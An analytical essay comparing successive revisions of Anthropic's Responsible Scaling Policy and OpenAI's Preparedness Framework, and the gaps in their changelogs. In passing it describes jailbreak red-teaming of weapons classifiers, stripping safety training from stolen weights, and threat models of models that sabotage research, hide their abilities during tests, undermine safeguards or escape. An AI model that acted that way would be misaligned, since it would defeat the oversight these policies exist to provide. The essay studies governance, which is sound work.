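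The practical loss was smaller than this history suggests. Version 2.1 added two higher thresholds, one for models that give substantial help to a state's weapons programme and one for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had described these next dangers seven weeks before it released its first model under ASL-3. It had not described the ASL-4 safeguards, but it promised to do so for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

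### Insiders, eight days before ASL-3

Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard covered most threats from Anthropic's staff. A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, a change it describes on its website as a "minor revision". The standard took effect eight days later.

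The new footnote counts an insider as sophisticated if the person has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. A researcher who works with these systems every day therefore qualifies even without knowing anything about hacking. Employees who can't get such access are basic insiders, however skilled they are. Because the standard excludes sophisticated insiders, it leaves out the employees who could most easily take the weights. The changelog entry uses the word "sophisticated" without defining it, so someone who reads only the entry will probably think it refers to spies.

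Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. In its view, the few employees capable of theft would not significantly affect the risk.

This argument considers how many people might steal the model, but the danger depends on how many people end up with it. A single employee could give everyone access by posting the weights online. Anthropic could not recall those copies, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. In 2023, Anthropic warned that anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. If theft hardly matters for this threshold, it is also hard to see why the policy requires a security standard against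 outside thieves.

Anthropic could answer that it has vetted its staff, whereas outside thieves are numerous and hostile. It could add that an employee who stole a model would be more likely to sell it to one buyer than to publish it. Guarding against people who need the weights for their daily work is also expensive and slows research. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on how many people can request access, and the changelog gives no number, only the phrase "relatively small".

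The second reason concerns models that can automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic wrote that the threat at this threshold is generally sabotage by the model itself, not theft of the weights. Seven months earlier, it had expected automated AI research to require security strong enough to stop theft by states. It had since split that threshold in two and kept the expectation for the higher one. The split explains some of the change, but not why the policy still requires the ASL-3 security standard at the lower threshold, since protecting the weights from theft does little to prevent sabotage by the model.

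None of this shows that Anthropic's security got worse. In October 2024 it published plans to replace permanent access to model weights with temporary access, which would require a written justification and another employee's approval, and to use fake weights as bait for thieves. Those controls may all have been in place in May, but the amendment removed the duty to show that they would stop an employee with access. If Anthropic could not show this in time, it could have kept the standard and recorded the shortfall under a provision of its policy that let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures with the same level of assurance and share the plan with the board.

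### What the changelog left out

Readers could have found the insider footnote by comparing the texts, but they needed the changelog to learn the argument behind it and see how poorly that argument fits the rest of the policy. The entry for version 2.1 also drew attention to a missing promise, which was easy to overlook because Anthropic had rewritten the whole text.

But the changelog is incomplete by Anthropic's own standard. Version 2.1 requires Anthropic to record "any differences from the prior draft", while the entry for version 2.0 lists only "the most notable changes". The changelog omits, or describes only in general terms, several other relaxations made between the 2023 text and version 2.1.

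| Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.1 (2025) | Changelog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic will manage its finances so that it can afford a pause in training | No such commitment | Not mentioned |
| Expert attacks on an ASL-3 model before release must cover cybersecurity | Cyberattacks are under investigation, with no threshold | Not mentioned |
| States cannot steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense" | Attacks in which a state specifically targets Anthropic are out of scope | "Clarified" which attackers are in scope |
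| Anthropic logs all internal use of ASL-3 models, keeps the logs for 30 days and monitors them | "Any necessary retention of logs" | Requirements are "less prescriptive" |
| Anthropic may loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor creates a serious risk by going ahead without equivalent ones | Not mentioned |

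The 2023 rule on logs would have been useful later. It covered internal research and training, which would probably have included the contractors' feedback platforms. An employee who noticed that nobody was monitoring conversations there could have pointed to a specific sentence that Anthropic was breaking.

The most important change concerns competitors. In 2023, Anthropic's example of an emergency was a rogue state bringing the world close to catastrophe, and the company wrote that the dangers of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By March 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had none, on the grounds that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. The 2026 rewrite rests largely on the same concern,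 but someone who read only the 2024 and 2025 changelog entries would not have known that Anthropic had already made this exception.

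## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the end of its unconditional pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the central promise of the earlier versions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described that promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an earlier wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safety work.

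Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions, at first for an extreme emergency and later for reckless competitors. Anthropic would have had to invoke one of them to go ahead, until version 3.0 made going ahead the default.

For each dangerous ability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. Beside that plan, it lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk low but "cannot commit to following" alone.

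Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers and its own plans differ most for AI that could do the work of a large research team. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, whether through a state-backed team that uses or steals it, a malicious employee, or the model's own dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, get better at attacking its own safeguards, and publish the results. If it did all of this and still couldn't make the argument, the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Under the new policy, it promises to wait only in certain scenarios, set out in Appendix A.

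### When Anthropic still promises to wait

In the first scenario, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because delaying reduces that lead, the promise could lapse before the argument is ready, and Anthropic may then go ahead without it.

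In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' protections, as far as it can judge them, and will delay its own highly capable models until it does.

In the third scenario, a competitor adopts a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

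These scenarios leave out the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Suppose three companies are each about to finish a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic and one rival take strong precautions, and the third has published nothing about its own. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead. The second does not apply either, because the third company's silence leaves Anthropic without strong evidence that all its rivals are careful.

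The rewrite also reverses the effect of doubt. Anthropic used to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Under Appendix A, it has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it says it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Neither promise to delay covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help people make weapons. For such models, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever others do. It does not promise to hold a model back if those protections prove too weak.

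### The argument for the change

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action, in which each party acting alone cannot get the result that all of them could get together. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do, so a developer should judge its choices by their effect on the total.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards, others with weaker safeguards may carry on.
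3. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. This loss could be worse than the danger that the pause avoids.
5. A promise to pause whatever others do could therefore make the world less safe.

An executive told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

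In the blog post accompanying the policy, Anthropic gave three reasons why the problem had become pressing. It had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

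The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and the American political debate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

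Anthropic wrote that it could have avoided the difficulty by defining its future safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it rewrote the policy before it reached those levels. That was more honest, because a company that quietly weakens its definitions still technically keeps its promise, and outsiders may never notice the change.

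### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Let A be the risk from Anthropic's own models if it carries on. Let C be the risk from everyone else's models if Anthropic carries on, and P the risk from everyone else's if it pauses. The pause makes the world less safe only if

P > C + A.

The argument against pausing holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk from other companies by more than its own models add. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 unit of risk, and other companies would produce 10 units if Anthropic paused. If Anthropic's research and example lower those 10 units to 8, the total is 9, and a pause would increase risk. If they lower the 10 only to 9.5, the total is 10.5, and a pause would reduce risk. These numbers are invented. Anthropic has published no estimates of its own, and the argument doesn't establish which case is real.

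But a leading company also pushes its rivals to move faster, which raises C. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead gives the company more power to pull others towards good practice but "also accelerates the field". The argument in version 3.0 covers only the good influence that Anthropic would lose by pausing.

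Anthropic claims only that pausing alone "could" leave the world less safe, which is plausible. But a danger that arises in some circumstances is a reason for an exception in those circumstances, and Anthropic already had one for reckless competitors. To justify replacing the whole rule, it would also have to argue that it would need the exception so often that the rule would have little effect.

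There is little evidence for that claim. The RAND quotation is about SL5, while version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, even for AI that automates research. Anthropic also reports that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. It acknowledges that the situation in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen".

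The company has since tried something close to it on a small scale. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month of the rewrite, but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei later wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that by waiting, Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. On 30 November, the company announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and may delay the model further if its security and safety improvements are still inadequate in January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced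 models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

So a developer that holds back for a few months can stay at the frontier and do more safety research while it waits. This counts against the third step of the argument, but only for short delays. A two-year pause might well leave Anthropic studying models that its rivals had long overtaken. A company also gives up much less by withholding a finished model than by not training one, since it can still use the finished model internally.

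Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic had already mentioned it in October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. A false statement there carries legal risk. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the pause in releases did not interrupt its main business.

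### Could the argument excuse anything?

Almost every safeguard has drawbacks for the company that uses it, and some competitor will almost always do without it. If that justified dropping a commitment, almost any commitment could be dropped. The argument could even apply to the biological classifiers, which Anthropic promises to keep. Amodei says they block so many harmless requests that competitors win customers by advertising looser ones. Anthropic has kept them anyway, which shows that it does not use the argument whenever it would be convenient, but it still decides for itself when the drawbacks are too great.

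Other companies can reason the same way, each believing that it is more responsible than its rivals and that the world would be worse off if it fell behind. If they all believe this, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. The usual remedy is a promise to cooperate if the others do, such as the one in the second scenario in Appendix A. Such a promise can work only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing. Amodei has since proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, who could provide some evidence of what each company is doing.

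Version 3.0 does impose procedural requirements. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world, and justifies carrying on partly by the danger from its rivals, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. These requirements are useful because they would force the company to defend a specific decision in public, when critics could compare its argument with the facts.

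However, Anthropic nowhere names a level of risk that it would refuse to impose regardless of what its rivals did. The Seoul commitments, which it signed, called for such a limit. A limit would address most of the worry that the argument can excuse anything, and it would be worth having even if it were very high.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz devoted a long post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to the loss of trust. He thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but he thinks it broke important promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In his view, a company that withdraws a promise must face consequences even if its reasons are good, because otherwise people could learn nothing from a promise except what the company currently intends.

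*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, responded to this kind of criticism in advance. The writer expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning making commitments it could not later abandon. The writer argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression.

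The first half of this defence is correct, since every version of the policy allowed amendments. The second half is too generous to the 2023 version, under which Anthropic could make an exception only in an extreme emergency and could not use rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Readers were right to conclude from that version that Anthropic would hold back even if its rivals did not.

In the comments on the same post, readers argued over an earlier essay about policies of this type. One pointed out that the essay was mainly about influencing governments and that it discussed escape clauses. Another agreed, but quoted a promise that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" and thought it would be odd if this had carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying".

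Even before the rewrite, some critics did not believe the promise. A commenter in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* credited the policy with encouraging other companies to adopt their own, but called its presentation misleading. The commenter argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and that Anthropic was unlikely in practice to pause until its safeguards were sufficient. On this view, the rewrite removed little real protection, but Anthropic had received credit for a commitment it had not made.

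In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, narrowly favours being honest about constraints over keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering enough in return. It says that whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

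In a second post, Mowshowitz raised a different objection, about the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations. Anthropic presents the recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, so if its own conduct falls short of them, that conduct is not enough by its own account. Anthropic would agree, and would add that no single company's conduct can be enough. That answer is fair for security against states but weaker for measures that a company can take alone, such as restricting what its own employees may do with a model.

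The dispute continued in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, including the late release of Mythos and the strict biological filters. Those choices are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders want. But people value binding commitments because leaders and their incentives can change, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

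By the end of November, Amodei was writing that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, but that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out. Unlike the old promise, which came with thresholds and tests, the new promise depends on people changing their minds when they have strong reasons not to.

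### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with a requirement that Anthropic publish more information. Besides Risk Reports, it must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving its security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy work. Anthropic describes these as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, which it will grade openly. The public deadlines are meant to push different parts of the company to cooperate on work that brings in no revenue, as the ASL-3 requirements did before May 2025.

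Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will strive not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is a weak restraint because Anthropic will usually have other reasons, as it did when it loosened its rules in 2024.

Anthropic does make changes to its roadmap goals easy to find. It moves each goal it has completed or meaningfully altered to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, with the original wording and target date. This archive is more helpful than the policy's changelog.

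One of the archived goals shows how the grading works. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined, by 1 January 2027. The bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws, and the goal covered the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It would judge in a report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the participants.

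Anthropic built an automated system to attack its classifiers and compared the system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. The company declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

This may be a real achievement, and comparing the system with outside attackers is much better than just claiming improvement. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system, chose the comparison and judged the result. Deciding what is "more substantial in aggregate" takes a lot of judgment. If the bounty hunters found one universal jailbreak and the automated system found forty narrow ones, for example, Anthropic would have to decide which counted for more. The goal also covered classifiers for chemical weapons, but Anthropic describes the bounties in the comparison as attacks on its classifiers for biological weapons.

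Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the jailbreaks, because doing so would help attackers. It could still give both sets of findings, without labels, to an outside expert and ask which was stronger. Bounty participants cannot make this comparison because they know only what they found.

A goal like this also covers only what the company thought to measure. When Anthropic set it, the biological classifiers had been missing from the contractors' feedback platforms for nine months. A company can get very good at attacking its own filters without learning that they are switched off somewhere else.

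### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July 2026. The best-known change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from 2 April, is a statement that Appendix A does not prevent the company from holding back in cases the appendix does not cover, and that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, so the statement mainly clarifies this for readers who thought it had given up pausing altogether. What the company did in the autumn was consistent with the statement, but considering a delay and deciding against it would have been equally consistent.

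The changelog for version 3.1 also mentions a change in "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report after the company's experts had drafted it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which it may use to improve the report, and the word "separate" is gone. The changelog does not mention any change in who gives the feedback. The difference may be unintended, but reviewers who did not write a report are more likely to find its mistakes.

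Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust may now ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about that choice. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on its training, tests and safeguards. This makes the trust less dependent on what executives choose to tell it at the end of the process, although executives still prepare the briefings. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons.

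Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and limited which employees see the complete Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read them without redactions. Now Anthropic must show the complete version to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular staff see one with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share as widely, especially as the company grew.

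That is a normal security precaution, but it weakens a check the policy relies on. Anthropic counts on employees to object if the public version leaves out something an outside researcher would need. By its own description, the facts it now withholds from most employees are among the most relevant. The policy also does not specify who chooses the 200, and a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. Still, 200 is a lot of potential objectors, and far more people than most companies would trust with such a document.

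Two other changes in version 3.4 affect outside readers. Anthropic must now disclose where it has redacted the public version of a report, which it says it was already doing. A report also need only describe the company as of a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so it may omit anything that happened after that date.

### A link in place of a list

The changelog contains five numbered explanations for version 3.4 but only two sentences on version 3.0, by far the largest revision. Those sentences describe the update as a comprehensive rewrite and refer readers to the blog post for a summary. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on policy changes, but it covers only those made since the previous report.

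In the blog post, Anthropic explains its thinking more fully than in any changelog entry and admits that parts of its original strategy failed. But as a record of changes, the post falls short of Anthropic's own standard, because it does not list the differences from the previous version. It says the company has separated its plans from its recommendations and adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments". It does not mention Appendix A or use the word "pause".

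## OpenAI's revisions of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework far less often than Anthropic has revised its own. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it would change the framework again.

In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model copying itself and doing AI research without human help. Each risk had four levels, from "low" to "critical". OpenAI planned to score each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. The second score determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further.

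OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI can release a High model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The changelog in Appendix A has twelve items.

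| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Yes |
| Release | Only at "medium" or below after safeguards | At High, if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | Only as a better way to assess safeguards |
| Further development | Only at "high" or below after safeguards, except for safety work | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only as "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" |
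| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category, with no levels | Yes |
| Surviving and copying itself | Enough for "critical" | Research category, with no levels | Yes |
| Automated AI research | "Critical" if a model can do AI research fully autonomously | Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | New category, but not the higher bar |
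| Helping experts create new weapons | "High" for any novel threat | Critical for highly dangerous ones, otherwise no level | No |
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | "Critical" if across all software | Critical if in many well-protected critical systems | No |
| Fine-tuned versions | Test versions trained for the specific misuse | Fine-tune if attackers could, for example if OpenAI releases the weights | Only as "more detail" |
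| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including after each doubling of effective compute | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| Outside audits | Independent auditors check the results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | No |
| Unknown dangers | Continual search for new kinds of risk | Periodic review of the categories | No |
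| Reports to leaders and the board | Monthly | No fixed schedule | No |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | No requirement | Yes |
| Less careful competitors | No exception | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Yes, but not that they may fall |

### From "medium" to High

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider "high risk" models. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, while the new level is assigned without counting them. Suppose a model could teach a novice to make a known weapon, but its filters reliably block such requests. OpenAI could release it under either version, because the first would lower its score from "high" to "medium" once safeguards were counted, and the second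 allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (Mowshowitz) calls the new rules a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments, but concedes that they make no functional difference on this point.

OpenAI made a bigger change to how it assesses safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on. A model that had answered 80 of 100 dangerous questions might then answer only five and look safe, even though someone with a good jailbreak could still get the other 75 answers. OpenAI had said it would look for the worst known case, but by 2025 it called the method "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, agrees that the method was flawed, because safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question.

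Under the second version, OpenAI examines the safeguards themselves. It can argue that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a way to measure how well it works and a standard the safeguard must meet.

This is a better method, but it gives outsiders less to hold OpenAI to. The framework doesn't say how much assurance is enough, and the commentary points out that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any danger. OpenAI records its assessment in an internal Safeguards Report and promises to publish information about the safeguards for High models, though it may redact or summarise that information. Under the old scheme, OpenAI would at least have had to claim publicly that a model scored "medium" on a defined scale.

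### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI rated how persuasive a model was by comparing it with human persuaders. A "medium" model could be as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and a "high" one as persuasive as a person who changes the direction of a country. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI said would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

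In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and, according to Goldman and Kahn, said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release. It now relies on restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on watching for misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI's main reasons were that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content, and that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. Under those criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

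The second reason is convincing for a model that writes good opinion pieces, but much less so for a model that could control nation-states, because such a model could easily cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may have come to think such a model is implausible, but it did not say so. Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed the last criterion because people can usually correct a false belief later. He objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could persuade people not to correct it.

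Other experts were divided over the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said it ignored especially vulnerable people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended it, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports the removal, though with some worry about manipulation and deception.

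A risk being hard to measure is a good reason not to attach strict rules to it, but not to drop it from the framework. In the same revision, OpenAI created research categories for risks that it could not yet measure rigorously, and it promised to develop tests for them and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It included nuclear weapons in these categories but not persuasion. The old persuasion category had also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Parts of these survive in the research categories, which cover models that hide their abilities during tests or undermine their safeguards.

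Outsiders lost a published rating they could have tracked across models. In May 2026, harmful manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet legal requirements.

### If a competitor takes fewer precautions

The second version also introduced an exception for cases in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, provided that it

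- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the overall risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. For example, if criminals can already get a model that will plan a cyberattack, they gain little from a second one. Anthropic already had a similar exception in a footnote by then, and it later based its 2026 rewrite on a broader form of the argument.

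Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that any of its safety promises could change. Two other critics of the framework were more favourable. Mowshowitz liked the duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, because this would draw attention to another company's recklessness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the exception might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but expressed doubt that OpenAI would stay ahead of its competitor.

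The fourth condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless competitor at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. Only the second condition would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Mowshowitz would require OpenAI to name the competitor and let a trusted third party check that OpenAI's precautions include all of the competitor's and more.

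OpenAI's reasoning also supports only part of the exception. A competitor's unguarded model may make filters on OpenAI's products less useful, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape or attack someone. Yet the exception applies to all the safeguards for a kind of ability, including those against a misaligned model. An exception limited to safeguards against misuse by customers would fit the reasoning better.

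OpenAI may also be able to accept weaker safeguards without meeting the four conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews each release, considers the risk already posed by other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless competitor could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review. OpenAI may intend the conditions to apply to ordinary reviews too, but it has not written that down.

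### How complete is the changelog?

Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on Appendix A because it is incomplete. He gives no separate list of omissions, but a comparison of the two versions confirms that some changes are missing. OpenAI called its twelve items "key changes", so it did not claim to have listed everything.

The best-known disputed change concerns fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the new framework no longer required this. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

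Adler was right, though OpenAI still promises to test a version that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, and gives fine-tuning as an example of the testing it should do if it plans to release the weights. Letting customers fine-tune a model later can also trigger a new assessment. But removing refusals only reveals capabilities a model already has, whereas fine-tuning on virology papers, for example, might add to them. Someone who stole the weights could do such fine-tuning even if OpenAI never released them. The framework requires strong security for High models partly because someone might steal them, so it is odd that the tests for deciding whether a model is High leave out fine-tuning, a thief's most obvious next step.

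The changelog describes this change as providing "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities. The new passage is more detailed, but a reader of the changelog would not guess that a promise had been removed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleges that OpenAI had ignored both this promise and its promise of independent audits, and calls the new wording on outside testing weaker but more honest. If OpenAI had not been keeping these promises, the changelog was the natural place to disclose that.

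Some of the other entries are hard to interpret without both versions. OpenAI wrote that it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role in its work. But "medium" was the highest score at which the first version allowed a release. OpenAI probably meant that nothing depended on the difference between "low" and "medium", which is true. In the entry on competitors, OpenAI promises an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" but doesn't mention that it may lower them. It was more open in the blog post announcing the framework, where it said it might adjust its requirements.

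In the entry on governance, OpenAI says only that it has clarified the process, then describes the Safety Advisory Group's role. Under the first version, from 2023, OpenAI's leaders had to consult the board when they appointed the group, and the board was to receive documentation without having to ask for it. The second version contains neither rule, though a board committee can still demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The first version also required anyone proposing a change to the framework to submit the evidence for and against it. Under the second, the group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the proposer no longer has to submit that evidence.

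Changes to the thresholds are the easiest to miss. Mowshowitz reread his analysis of the first version before studying the second, and he thought OpenAI had strengthened the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It did in one respect, because it now compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. But a model that helps an expert develop a new weapon of moderate danger was "high" in 2023 and now has no level. A model that lets anyone make a known weapon has moved from "critical" to High.

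OpenAI also failed to log changes that made the framework stricter. For example, it did not mention that it had lowered the threshold for Critical cyber abilities, or that large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities now calls for safeguards against misalignment. A company trying to hide the changes that loosened its framework would have had good reason to publicise these stricter ones. The omissions look more like the result of summarising a complete rewrite in a page and a half, and a redline would have avoided most of them.

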